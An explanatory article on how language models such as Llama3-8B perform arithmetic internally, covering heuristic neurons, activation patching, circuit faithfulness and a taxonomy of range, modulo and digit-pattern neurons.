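# Heuristic neurons in language-model arithmetic: input ranges, number patterns and whether networks learn general algorithms

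## Neurons, circuits and the question of how a model adds

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Llama3-8B is an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. Given the text "226 − 68 =", it continues with "158" in one step, without any written working. It learned to do this by predicting text, without anyone programming subtraction into it, and researchers who study how such networks work internally disagree about what exactly it learned.

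One prominent answer is that the model relies on heuristic neurons, which are single units that fire for a simple numerical pattern, such as a result between 150 and 180, and each push the output slightly towards numbers that fit. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argued this in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* for four open models, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In a rival account, models place numbers on circles and add them by adding angles, which would be much closer to a general method. Most of the evidence for either account comes from models of 1 to 70 billion parameters doing short sums without written steps, and it may not hold for larger models or models that reason in writing.

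### Three ways to get to 158

The model could have memorised the answer. Memorisation here means storing a separate answer for every problem, so a stored answer to 226 − 68 would not help with 227 − 68. Nikankin and colleagues mostly use operands (the two numbers in a problem) from 0 to 300, which makes 90,601 possible additions, and a network with billions of parameters could plausibly store that many answers.

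A model could instead run an algorithm, a procedure that uses the same steps for every pair of numbers and always gives the right result. To work out 226 − 68 by column subtraction, for example, you borrow a ten, take 8 from 16 and write 8, then borrow again, take 6 from 11 and write 5, and finally write the remaining 1. The same steps work on forty-digit numbers. A network of fixed size could at best run such a procedure up to some limit.

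A heuristic is a partial rule that holds for a whole class of problems and narrows down the answer without fixing it. For 226 − 68, one rule might put the result between 150 and 180, which leaves 31 candidates. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 8, to require a result that ends in 8, which leaves 158, 168 and 178. A rule about remainders on division by 3 then removes 168 and 178. None of these rules can subtract, but together they give the answer. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* claims that models work roughly like this, using many such rules in no particular order, which its subtitle calls a "bag of heuristics". Real neurons are less exact than the rules in this example, because they fire in degrees and miss some cases.

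Heuristics are hard to separate cleanly from either algorithms or memorisation. If a network had such rules for every range and remainder and applied them without error, it would solve every problem within its limits, and it would be hard to say why that is not an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues themselves describe their heuristics as memorised rules. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found an overlap between heuristics and memorisation in a model that had memorised particular training examples. The model's neuron activations after memorisation carried the stored answers, and restoring the activations from before memorisation sharply reduced recall of those examples while hardly affecting held-out problems.

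The accounts predict different mistakes. A model that only memorises should fail on problems absent from its training data, whereas a model with a bag of heuristics should fail on clusters of problems where its rules are weak or misfire. A model that runs an exact algorithm should not fail at all. But a network can also run an algorithm imprecisely, so errors alone do little to show which account is right, and researchers have had to examine the network's internal computations.

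### From tokens to logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or numbers. Llama3-8B, for example, splits "226 − 68 =" into the four tokens "226", "−", "68" and "=". The model converts each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama3-8B. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream.

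Each layer consists of attention and an MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron, also called a "feed-forward layer"). Attention moves information between positions, for instance from the position of "226" to that of "=". The MLP layer transforms the vector at each position separately. The model predicts the next token from the last position, here the "=", so information about both operands has to reach that position. In Llama3-8B, a few attention components copy it there, and the MLP layers in the second half of the model do most of the remaining computation.

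After the last layer, the model computes the dot product of the vector at "=" with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each dot product is a token's logit, its score before softmax turns all the scores into probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that because the residual stream is a sum, the logit of "158" is also a sum, with one term for each component that wrote to the stream. (A normalisation step rescales the vector before the dot product, so the split is exact only if one treats the scale as fixed.) One can therefore ask how much a single part of the network contributed to an answer.

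### The MLP layer as a sum over neurons

The same split goes one level further down. An MLP layer consists of hidden units, the neurons, of which Llama3-8B has about 14,000 per layer. If $x$ is the vector that enters the layer, the output is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i} a_i(x)\, v_i .$$

Here $a_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$, a number measuring how strongly it fires, and $v_i$ is its output vector, which is set during training and is the same for every input. The input therefore changes only how much of $v_i$ the neuron writes. If $u_w$ is the vocabulary vector of token $w$, the neuron adds $a_i(x)\,(v_i \cdot u_w)$ directly to that token's logit. For example, if the activation were 2 and the dot product 0.3, the neuron would raise the logit of "158" by 0.6. It may also have an indirect effect, because later layers process its output.

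In the simplest design, the activation is $a_i(x) = \sigma(x \cdot k_i)$, where $k_i$ is an input vector and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. The nonlinearity is one reason to study individual neurons. Ferrando and colleagues explain that without it, one could rotate the hidden vector and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing the output, so no single coordinate would have a particular meaning. Applying $\sigma$ to each coordinate separately breaks that symmetry, which makes individual neurons more likely to have a meaning but doesn't guarantee it.

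In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) interpreted the equation in a way that arithmetic research later adopted. They call $k_i$ a key, which detects a pattern in the input, and $v_i$ a value, which favours the tokens likely to come next. To test this, they sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, collected the 25 text openings that activated each key most, and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. For example, one key was activated by texts that ended partway through a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7".

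The evidence for the values was thinner. In the upper layers, a value's top token matched the actual next word in the example that most strongly activated its key in up to 3.5 per cent of cases. Chance would give 0.0004 per cent, so the connection is real but weak. Geva and colleagues also found that a typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and that in at least about 68 per cent of examples the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. The idea that many weak contributions can add up to an answer that none of them ranks first is thus older than the work on arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues applied the scheme to numbers, with keys that match numerical patterns and values that hold plausible answers.

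Newer models complicate the picture a little. Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, among others, use gated MLP layers, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). In a gated layer the activation is a product of two terms,

$$a_i(x) = \mathrm{Swish}(x \cdot g_i)\,(x \cdot k_i),$$

where $g_i$ is a second input vector, the gate, and Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. When the gate term is near zero the neuron stays quiet whatever the other term is. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that the product can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so that the same neuron adds its output vector in some contexts and subtracts it in others. The sum over neurons still holds, and Nikankin and colleagues simply treat the whole product as the activation. But a list of the tokens that a Llama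 neuron's output vector favours tells only half the story: with a negative activation, the neuron lowers exactly those tokens.

### Why the numbers stop at 520 or 999

The way a model splits numbers into tokens determines how much of an answer it must compute at once. Gemma and Qwen models give each digit its own token (*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, 2026), so they can produce 158 as "1", then "5", then "8", with a full pass through the network for each digit and the earlier digits available as input. Llama 3 models have one token for every whole number from 0 to 999, and GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B have one for every whole number up to 520. When an answer is within this range, the model must produce it in one prediction at one position, so researchers know where to look for the result of the computation. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna,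 Sijan and Kalita, 2026) gives this as the reason for choosing Llama models.

Models can still add accurately under this restriction. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) took only the first token after the prompt as Llama-3-8B's answer and measured about 99 per cent accuracy on additions with sums between 200 and 999.

Studying models that read a whole number as one token may bias the findings, though. Column arithmetic needs separate digits, and a model that receives "226" as one token has to recover the digits before it can use them. Nikankin and colleagues concede that models with single-digit tokens might lead to different conclusions. I think this seriously limits any general claim about how language models add, because the models that are easiest to study are also the ones in which column arithmetic is hardest to carry out.

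### Changing activations

Activation patching replaces an activation inside the network with the value it had on another prompt, to see how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. For arithmetic, one can save a neuron's activation on "21 + 17 =", insert it while the model processes "226 − 68 =", and check whether the probability of "158" falls and that of "38" rises.

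The choice of the other prompt matters because patching only finds parts that deal with the difference between the two. A patch from "226 + 68 =" would find the parts that handle the operator but miss those that only represent the number 226. Patching can also miss redundant neurons. If either of two neurons is enough for the right answer, patching a wrong value into just one of them doesn't change the answer, so both look unimportant. This matters for a theory in which many overlapping rules support each answer.

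Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of swapping it. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many prompts. If a neuron's activation is near 2 on most arithmetic problems and rises to 5 for results between 150 and 180, zero ablation removes the baseline of 2 as well as the rise. Later layers may depend on that baseline, so removing it can push the network into a state it never reaches in normal use. Mean ablation roughly preserves the baseline and removes only the variation between problems.

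A circuit is the subset of components that accounts for a model's behaviour on one task, and faithfulness measures how well a proposed circuit does so. One mean-ablates everything outside the circuit and computes

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\varnothing)}{NL(M) - NL(\varnothing)},$$

where $NL$ is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token, $c$ is the circuit, $M$ the whole model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything ablated. If $NL$ is 1 for the whole model, 0.4 with everything ablated and 0.94 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9. That sounds like 90 per cent of the performance, but an $NL$ of 0.94 means that some wrong token has a higher logit than the right one, so on that problem the circuit gives a wrong answer. High faithfulness and high accuracy usually go together; they are still different measurements.

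### Reading activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a network's internal vectors. For arithmetic, that property is the answer. If a probe can recover 158 from the vector at "=" after layer 20 but not after layer 10, the answer became available in a simple form between those layers. The probe does not show that the model uses this information, so researchers pair probes with interventions.

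The logit lens needs no training. It multiplies a vector from inside the network by the vocabulary vectors, as if it were the network's final vector, to see which tokens it promotes. For the output vector of one neuron in layer 31 of Llama3-8B, the top numbers are 254, 255, 253 and 256, which makes the neuron's role fairly clear. The role of a neuron in layer 16 is less clear, because its top numbers are 922, 169, 322 and 258. That neuron may produce output that later layers use, or the lens may not work well at such an early layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens was biased towards certain tokens until the very end of the network.

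Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and this complicates all these methods. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows a neuron in an image classifier that fires for both dog noses and metal poles. Researchers usually notice such neurons by looking at the inputs that activate them most, which only works if the inputs are varied enough. A study that gives a model only sums can establish that a neuron fires for results between 150 and 180, but not what the same neuron does in a recipe or a court judgment.

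## Finding the few neurons that matter for arithmetic

Before anyone looked for heuristic neurons, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) worked out roughly where a language model computes the answer to an arithmetic question, in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. They worked mainly with GPT-J. Each prompt contained two solved examples followed by a question such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" Patching every neuron was impractical in a model with billions of parameters, so they patched one MLP or attention layer at a time, at one token position. They replaced the layer's output with its output on a question with different operands, then measured how the probabilities of the two questions' answers changed.

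The effects were large in the first MLP layer at the operand positions, and in attention layers 11 to 18 and the MLP layers around layer 20 at the last position. This suggests that attention carries the operands to the end of the prompt, where late MLP layers compute the result. But those late layers might have been handling the operands too, so Stolfo and colleagues ran a control using pairs of questions with different operands but the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. In this test, a layer should still have an effect if it carries operands, but not if it carries only the result. The late MLP layers' share of the total effect of all MLP layers (on a logarithmic scale) fell from 40.2 to 4.4 per cent, while the effect of attention hardly changed. The same drop appeared in three other models. When GPT-J only had to retrieve a number from the prompt, the late MLP layers' share was 8.7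 per cent, so their role in arithmetic is not just to output numbers.

Stolfo and colleagues also compared "neurons" in layer 19, using the word for the 4,096 coordinates of the layer's output rather than its hidden units. The top 400 for sums written in digits and the top 400 for sums written in words overlapped by 50 per cent, against 9.8 per cent expected by chance. Each hidden unit writes to all of those coordinates, so this result doesn't identify which hidden units do the arithmetic.

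### How much a patch matters

Nikankin and colleagues repeated the search in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J and extended it to individual neurons. For each operator (+, −, × and ÷), they used 100 problems to find the circuit and another 100 to evaluate it. Prompts such as "226 − 68 =" included no solved examples, because a model might use extra components to read them. They kept only problems that the model answered correctly.

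For a problem with answer $r$, they drew a random second problem with a different answer $r'$, such as 21 + 17, and patched in one component's activation from it. They scored the patch with a formula from Stolfo and colleagues, which simplifies to

$$E(r,r') = \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} - 1\right) + \left(\frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)} - 1\right)\right].$$

$P$ is a token's probability before the patch and $P^*$ its probability afterwards. The first term is the relative increase in the probability of the other problem's answer. The second is the drop in the correct answer's probability, divided by its probability after the patch. Suppose a patch raises the probability of "38" from 0.001 to 0.003 and lowers that of "158" from 0.8 to 0.4. The terms are 2 and 1, and the effect is their average, 1.5. A patch that changes neither probability has an effect of 0.

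Because both terms are ratios, tiny probabilities can dominate the score. If the probability of "38" rises from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, the first term alone is 9, although the model still answers 158. The ratios are also asymmetric. Doubling the probability of "38" adds 1 to the first term, but halving it subtracts only 0.5, so a component that does each equally often gets a positive average. The score is therefore better for ranking components than for measuring how much each one contributes to the answer. Nikankin and colleagues found much the same top components when they used logits instead of probabilities, and Stolfo and colleagues found the same sites with log probabilities. Those checks concern layers and attention heads, and the ranking of individual neurons with middling scores may be less stable.

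### The circuit in Llama3-8B

Each layer's attention consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with its own pattern of which positions to copy from. Very few of Llama3-8B's 1,024 heads had a noticeable effect on arithmetic, and the MLP layers mattered more.

The first MLP layer acts at the positions of the operands and the operator. No important attention head moves information between those positions before this layer, so Nikankin and colleagues could study it by feeding the model single numbers from 0 to 300. One neuron fires for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and a third for numbers that end in 8. The layer thus adds numerical properties to each token, including properties of its digits, before the model combines the operands. About 1 per cent of the layer's neurons were enough for high faithfulness.

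Three heads then copy information to the "=" for all four operators. Counting layers from 0, as Nikankin and colleagues do, a head in layer 2 copies the operator, one in layer 15 copies the second operand, and one in layer 16 copies the first. It seems that each head carries information about a single token and that the operands first come together at the "=". The position of "68" could have contained a partial result by layer 15, since attention lets it read the earlier "226", but the circuit performed just as well when Nikankin and colleagues cut off all earlier attention into the positions that the three heads read from.

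From layer 16 on, the MLP layers at the "=" token write the answer. Part of the evidence comes from linear probes that Nikankin and colleagues trained at every layer and position to pick the correct answer out of 1,000 candidates. The probes succeeded only at the last position and only from about layer 16. Naganna and colleagues trained similar probes on the same model, but these passed 50 per cent accuracy only at layer 19 and peaked at 92 per cent at layer 29. The training set had fewer than eight problems per answer (about 7,500 problems for 990 answers), which may explain some of the delay. Either way, the answer becomes readable gradually over many layers.

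Other researchers have found the same handover with different methods. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) kept the positions in Llama-3-8B from exchanging information about the operands until layer 15 by replacing each position's vector with its average over problems that have the same token there. They then let the last position read the others in layers 15 and 16 only. On sums of three numbers, the restricted model still solved 99.5 per cent of the problems that the full model solved. Their averages kept the operator fixed, which would explain why they could do without the head in layer 2. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* reports that removing all attention after the layer in which the first operand arrives hardly affects addition, but that removing that layer's attention as well reduces accuracy to about zero. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) likewise found attention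 layers that bring in the operands before the MLP layers act, in both Llama models and in Olmo 2 7B.

Multiplication fits this picture less well. Nikankin and colleagues measured an average faithfulness of 0.96 for a circuit that pools the heads of all four operators. They also built a circuit for each operator:

| Operator | Attention heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| + | 6 | 0.97 |
| − | 6 | 0.98 |
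| × | 20 | 0.90 |
| ÷ | 6 | 0.96 |

After layer 16, the circuits for addition and subtraction contain only MLP layers, but those for multiplication and division also contain some attention heads. Five of the twenty multiplication heads are after layer 16, the last of them in layer 22, and one division head is in layer 18. Nikankin and colleagues' argument that the late MLP layers must write the answer, because the circuit contains nothing else at that depth, therefore applies fully only to addition and subtraction. Multiplication was also the hardest two-operand operation for Mamidanna and colleagues, whose model with two layers of information transfer kept 99 per cent of the correct subtractions but only 71 per cent of the correct multiplications.

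These circuits include every MLP layer in full, so a faithfulness of 0.96 means that one can replace nearly all the attention heads with their averages. It doesn't measure how many neurons the model needs.

### Two hundred neurons per layer

Llama3-8B has about 229,000 neurons from layer 16 on, and patching each of them on 100 problems would take about 23 million runs per operator, so several researchers have looked for shortcuts. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) scores each neuron by how much it raises the log probability of the predicted token, then looks for the neurons whose scores change most after an intervention on an attention head. This method doesn't require patching individual neurons. Naganna and colleagues first estimate every neuron's effect from gradients, then patch only the 2,000 neurons with the highest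 estimates in each layer.

Nikankin and colleagues patched individual neurons and found that very few had a large effect. They then kept only the highest-ranked neurons in each layer from 16 on, set the others to their average activations, and measured faithfulness again. Two hundred neurons per layer, about 1.4 per cent (the paper rounds it to 1.5), were enough for high faithfulness. Over 16 layers, that is 3,200 neurons per operator. The other three models also needed only a small share of their neurons from layer 39 of 80 on in Llama3-70B, layer 14 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 17 of 28 in GPT-J.

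The 200 neurons were enough in an experiment where the early layers still ran in full and the neurons outside the selection still wrote their average output. This shows that those other neurons don't need to vary from one problem to the next, but not that one could delete them. Other neurons may also be able to perform the same function as the 200, since patching one neuron at a time can miss redundant ones.

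Still, the result makes it much easier to study how the model adds. A researcher can plot the activations of 3,200 neurons against both operands and sort the neurons by pattern, and Nikankin and colleagues later did this with an automatic labelling procedure.

### How much the operators share

Nikankin and colleagues ranked the neurons separately for each operator and compared the resulting sets. The average overlap between two operators was 54 per cent, measured as intersection over union (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one). They call this overlap relatively low and write that roughly 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operator are unique, so they treat the neurons as four separate circuits.

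But intersection over union makes the overlap look smaller than most readers would expect. If two sets of $n$ neurons have $m$ in common, their union contains $2n - m$ neurons, so

$$\frac{m}{2n-m} = 0.54 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \frac{2 \times 0.54}{1.54}\,n \approx 0.70\,n .$$

Two operators therefore share about 70 per cent of each set, or some 2,240 of 3,200 neurons. Random sets of 200 neurons per layer would share fewer than three per layer, about 1.4 per cent. The figure of 45 per cent seems to come from subtracting 54 from 100. A neuron unique to addition must be missing from the sets for all three other operators, and on average only about 30 per cent of one operator's neurons are missing from another's set. The share of unique neurons can therefore hardly be much above 30 per cent, and it is probably lower.

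I think the numbers fit four operators that share most of their neurons, with some extra neurons for each, better than they fit four separate circuits. Sharing neurons that promote particular results would make sense, since a neuron that raises the logits of 150 to 180 is as useful for 80 + 78 as for 226 − 68. But a shared neuron could still do different things for different operators, such as responding to the result in addition and to one operand in division, and the overlap figure wouldn't show the difference.

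### The problems the models get wrong

All of this describes how the models behave on problems they solve. How much of their arithmetic that covers depends heavily on the model, as the accuracies that Nikankin and colleagues report for bare prompts with operands from 0 to 300 show:

| Operator | Llama3-8B | Llama3-70B | Pythia-6.9B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
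| − | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| × | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| ÷ | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

The high division scores of Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J are mostly an artefact of the problems used. Nikankin and colleagues use integer division, which drops the remainder, so the answer is 0 whenever the first operand is smaller than the second. They point out that this happens in exactly half of the 90,300 possible problems. In another quarter the answer is 1. A rule that answers 0 if the first operand is smaller and 1 otherwise would score 0.75, as much as Pythia-6.9B and slightly more than Llama3-70B. Mamidanna and colleagues tested only divisions without a remainder, with operands up to 100, and measured 0.22 for Pythia and 0.31 for GPT-J. Division also inflates the averages that Nikankin and colleagues report for Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, because they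 appear to weight each operator by its number of possible problems, which gives division about 40 per cent of the weight. A plain mean of the four scores would be 0.34 for Pythia-6.9B.

It makes sense to select only problems the model answers correctly, because when the model fails, it is unclear what the circuit should explain. This selection removes few additions and subtractions for Llama3-8B, but 96 per cent of the subtractions for Pythia-6.9B. The remaining 4 per cent may be unusual, for instance because those problems were common in the training data, so a circuit that explains them may not be the one the model uses for subtraction in general. In division, many of the selected problems can have the answer 0. If Pythia-6.9B solves all such problems, they make up two thirds of its correct divisions, and a search on a random sample of these divisions would mostly find neurons that detect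 which operand is larger. Naganna and colleagues reduce this bias by choosing problems with as many different answers as possible.

A model that answers a bare prompt wrongly may also still be able to compute the right answer. With two solved examples in the prompt, Stolfo and colleagues measured 78 per cent accuracy for GPT-J on subtraction, compared with 9 per cent in the table. They also phrased the questions differently and restricted results to between 1 and 300, so the examples may not account for the whole gap. Naganna and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B solved 75 per cent of eligible multiplications written in symbols and 97 per cent of the same set written as Python code. So the model could probably solve some of the excluded problems if the prompt made the task clearer.

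The selection of problems also affects how to interpret the faithfulness scores. The full model ranks the right answer first on every selected problem, so the scores measure only how well the circuit reproduces correct answers. They don't measure whether it also reproduces the model's mistakes, which would be good evidence that the circuit is the real mechanism. This matters for the dispute over algorithms because a bag of heuristics and an exact procedure give the same answers wherever both are right. Naganna and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and tested some failed problems, but only ones the model had solved in another format.

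## Types of heuristic neuron: ranges, remainders and digit patterns

To find out what the important neurons do, Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation at the "=" on a grid of problems, with one operand on each axis. They defined five types of heuristic from the shapes that recurred in these plots. They acknowledge that the types therefore depend on which patterns people can recognise. Some of the important neurons fit none of the five types.

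### The five types

Each type is a template, and a heuristic fills in its parameters. For example, "the result is between 150 and 180" is a heuristic of the "range" type.

| Type | The neuron fires when | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a number lies between $a$ and $b$ | $b-a$ is 10, 30, 50 or 100 (for division 2, 10 or 100) |
| Modulo | a number leaves remainder $m$ on division by $n$ | $n$ is 2 to 9, 11, 13 or 15; $m$ is 0 to $n-1$ |
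| Pattern | a number fits a three-digit template | each place holds a digit, or a dot for any digit |
| Identical operands | the two operands are equal | none |
| Multi-result | the result belongs to a small set of unrelated numbers | 2 to 4 numbers, division only |

In range, modulo and pattern heuristics, the number can be either operand or the result.

Range labels are approximate because Nikankin and colleagues tested only evenly spaced intervals. A neuron that fires for second operands from 105 to 205, for example, gets the label 100 to 200. Their formula starts intervals of length 50 at multiples of 16 and intervals of length 100 at multiples of 33. But their labels include 250 to 300 and 100 to 200, which don't start at those multiples, so they probably used a different spacing.

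The modulo type excludes the moduli 12, 14 and everything from 16 upwards because no neuron matched them. It also excludes 10 and 100 because patterns already cover them. A pattern treats every number as having three digits, so 68 becomes 068. The template "..8" fits every number that ends in 8, "1.2" fits 102, 112 and so on up to 192, and a template without dots fits only one number.

The multi-result type is looser than the others because its parameters come from the neuron itself. Nikankin and colleagues take the division problems whose answers the neuron promotes most and check whether two to four results account for enough of them. One neuron in layer 24 has the result set 1, 2, 7 and 8. Its ten most promoted number tokens include 7 and 8 but not 1 or 2, and most of the others are large numbers such as 446 and 770.

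### Shapes on the grid

Suppose we plot a neuron's activation with the first operand on the vertical axis and the second on the horizontal axis. A neuron that fires when the first operand is between 0 and 50 produces a horizontal band, and one that fires for a range of second operands produces a vertical band.

A range of sums or differences forms a diagonal band. To keep a sum at 255, the first operand has to fall by one whenever the second rises by one, so a band of sums slopes down to the right. A difference stays constant when both operands rise by the same amount, so a band of differences slopes up. The band for differences of 150 to 180 starts on the left edge, with problems such as 160 − 0, and ends on the top edge, with problems such as 300 − 140. It contains 4,216 problems, about 9 per cent of the subtractions with operands up to 300 and no negative result. Products in a given range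 lie between two curves, and quotients lie in a wedge that widens from the lower left corner.

Neurons that respond to remainders produce striped patterns. A neuron that fires when the first operand leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 is active on every fifth row. A similar condition on the sum gives diagonal stripes, which form a checkerboard if the neuron fires for even sums. If both operands must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, the neuron fires on a lattice of points that contains one problem in 25.

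The shape of a digit pattern depends on which digits it fixes. The operand pattern "..8" gives a thin line every ten rows or columns, ".5." gives a band ten wide in every hundred, and "1.." gives a single band a hundred wide. A pattern that matches identical operands gives only the main diagonal.

A neuron needs information about only one operand to produce a horizontal or vertical band. To produce a diagonal band, it must combine the operands itself or receive a vector in which earlier layers have combined them.

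### Direct and indirect heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues call a heuristic direct if the neuron's activation depends on both operands and its output vector raises the logits of the answers that fit the pattern. One example is the neuron for differences between 150 and 180, which raises the logits of "158" and neighbouring numbers when it fires.

An indirect heuristic responds to one operand. For example, neuron 360 in layer 16 fires when the second operand of a subtraction ends in 8, as in 226 − 68. That digit doesn't narrow down the answer until the model combines it with the last digit of the first operand, so the neuron has no particular answer to promote. The number tokens that its output vector favours most are 369, 271, 761, 762 and 522, which have no obvious connection with its pattern. Nikankin and colleagues interpret such output as information for later layers.

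If that is right, indirect heuristics should mostly appear in earlier layers than direct ones, and the published examples fit this. Nikankin and colleagues show 16 randomly chosen neurons from Llama3-8B, four for each operator. The five with only operand labels are all in layers 16 and 17. Of the eleven with at least one label about the result, ten are in layer 21 or later.

The definitions don't cover every case, because a neuron can depend on both operands without representing the result. As Naganna and colleagues describe it, the labelling in practice treats conditions on operands as indirect and conditions on the result as direct.

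### Six neurons from Llama3-8B

The table lists six neurons by layer and number. The last column shows the five number tokens that each neuron's output vector favours most, except for the first neuron, for which Nikankin and colleagues give only the range.

| Neuron | Operator | Labels | Promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24/12439 | − | result 150 to 180 | numbers from 150 to 180 |
| 31/9208 | + | result 240 to 270; result 250 to 300; result ".5." | 254, 255, 253, 256, 250 |
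| 29/1647 | − | result divisible by 8 | 192, 384, 288, 576, 336 |
| 30/8806 | − | identical operands; result "000" | 0, 000, 00, 006, 002 |
| 17/1463 | + | both operands leave 2 on division by 5 | 2, 542, 792, 979, 372 |
| 16/10226 | + | first operand 0 to 50; first operand 0 to 100; second operand 0 to 100 | 922, 169, 322, 258, 873 |

The label of neuron 24/12439, the standard example of a heuristic neuron, matches the tokens it promotes. Neuron 31/9208 is more specific than its labels, since its ten most promoted tokens are the numbers from 250 to 259.

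The labels of neuron 29/1647 are also incomplete, because the neuron favours some multiples of 8 over others. Its top ten tokens are all divisible by 16, which would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times if it promoted all multiples of 8 equally. Six of the ten are above 300, too large to be answers to the subtractions that Nikankin and colleagues used. The output vector therefore seems to represent a property of numbers in general, and not just of the answers to these problems.

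Neuron 30/8806 fires for problems such as 137 − 137 and promotes 0. The three tokens it promotes most are "0", "00" and "000", which are separate tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary.

The label for neuron 17/1463 probably means that both operands must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, because Naganna and colleagues, who follow the same classification, count conditions on both operands separately from conditions on one. The sum of two such operands leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer must end in 4 or 9. But nine of the neuron's top ten tokens end in 2, so its output vector matches the operands better than the answer.

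Neuron 16/10226 fires when the first operand is at most 50 and the second is at most 100, so the sum is at most 150. Only three of the neuron's top ten tokens (129, 41 and 33) are 150 or less, which is consistent with an indirect heuristic.

### Where the types overlap

A number's last digit is its remainder on division by 10, and its last two digits are its remainder on division by 100. A neuron for results ending in 8 counts as a pattern neuron, but one could equally call it a modulo neuron. The last digit also determines the remainder on division by 2 or 5, the last two digits determine it for 4, and the last three for 8. Remainders on division by 3, 7, 9, 11 or 13 depend on every digit. The modulo type therefore includes both remainders that a model could work out from the final digits and remainders that require the whole number.

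Patterns also overlap with ranges. "2.." is the range from 200 to 299, and ".5." covers the ranges 50 to 59, 150 to 159, 250 to 259 and so on. Neuron 31/9208 is labelled ".5.", though its top tokens suggest that it only deals with the 250s. Among additions with operands up to 300, just 28 per cent of those that fit ".5." have a sum in the 250s. The matching procedure requires an overlap of at least 60 per cent, so a neuron for the 250s alone wouldn't get this label. If the label is right, the neuron must also support other sums with a 5 in the tens place, though less strongly.

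Some neurons do not fit a single type. For 226 − 68, Nikankin and colleagues show a neuron that fires when the second operand leaves a remainder between 5 and 25 on division by 50, as 68 does. This range repeats every 50 numbers, and none of their templates describes it. Neuron 31/2919 has the result labels ".6." and ".64", but its top ten tokens all end in 63 or 64, a narrow range within each hundred. Such neurons suggest that ranges and remainders may come from the same periodic representation of numbers.

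Several labels on one neuron can describe the same behavior. In subtraction, "identical operands" and "result 000" are the same condition, so the two labels of neuron 30/8806 are redundant. Neuron 30/9988 has three labels for multiplication: first operand divisible by 13, second operand divisible by 13, and result divisible by 13. Because 13 is prime, a product is divisible by 13 exactly when at least one operand is, so the result label covers the same cases as the two operand labels together. All of the neuron's top ten tokens are multiples of 13.

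Other labels add little information. Neuron 21/12521 has the labels "result 150 to 180" and "even result" for multiplication, but about three quarters of products are even. A division neuron in layer 25 has the label "result 0 to 100", which covers nearly all quotients.

Neurons can also be sorted by digit position, and a single group can include more than one of these types. *Modular Arithmetic* assigns neurons in Llama 3 8B to the units, tens or hundreds according to how well their activations separate problems with different digits in that position. A neuron for even results would belong with the units, and one for results from 200 to 299 with the hundreds. The researchers tested the groups with activation patching, which replaces activations in one problem with those from another. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773, so replacing only the units group's activations in the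 first problem with those from the second should change 578 to 573. Across 200 pairs of problems, patching one group produced exactly the intended answer in 51 per cent of cases for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds.

This is good evidence that the model can change one digit of an answer somewhat independently of the others, but weaker evidence that individual neurons should be classified by digit. The groups are very large, with about 60 per cent of each layer's neurons in one of them, compared with the 1.4 per cent that Nikankin and colleagues needed. The problems also involved no carrying, so the digits of the answer were independent by design.

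### How common each type is

Naganna and colleagues took the neurons that matter for addition whether the problem is written in symbols, Python code or words, and counted how many were of each type. The table gives their counts for the symbolic format in three Llama models. "Both" means a condition on both operands, and "value" means a single exact number.

| Family | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
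|---|---|---|---|
| Result pattern | 808 | 631 | 124 |
| Result modulo | 596 | 490 | 166 |
| Result range | 387 | 247 | 92 |
| Operand pattern | 222 | 170 | 147 |
| Operand range | 167 | 189 | 78 |
| Both range | 63 | 54 | 20 |
| Both modulo | 22 | 15 | 18 |
| Result value | 22 | 5 | 0 |
| Operand modulo | 17 | 11 | 32 |

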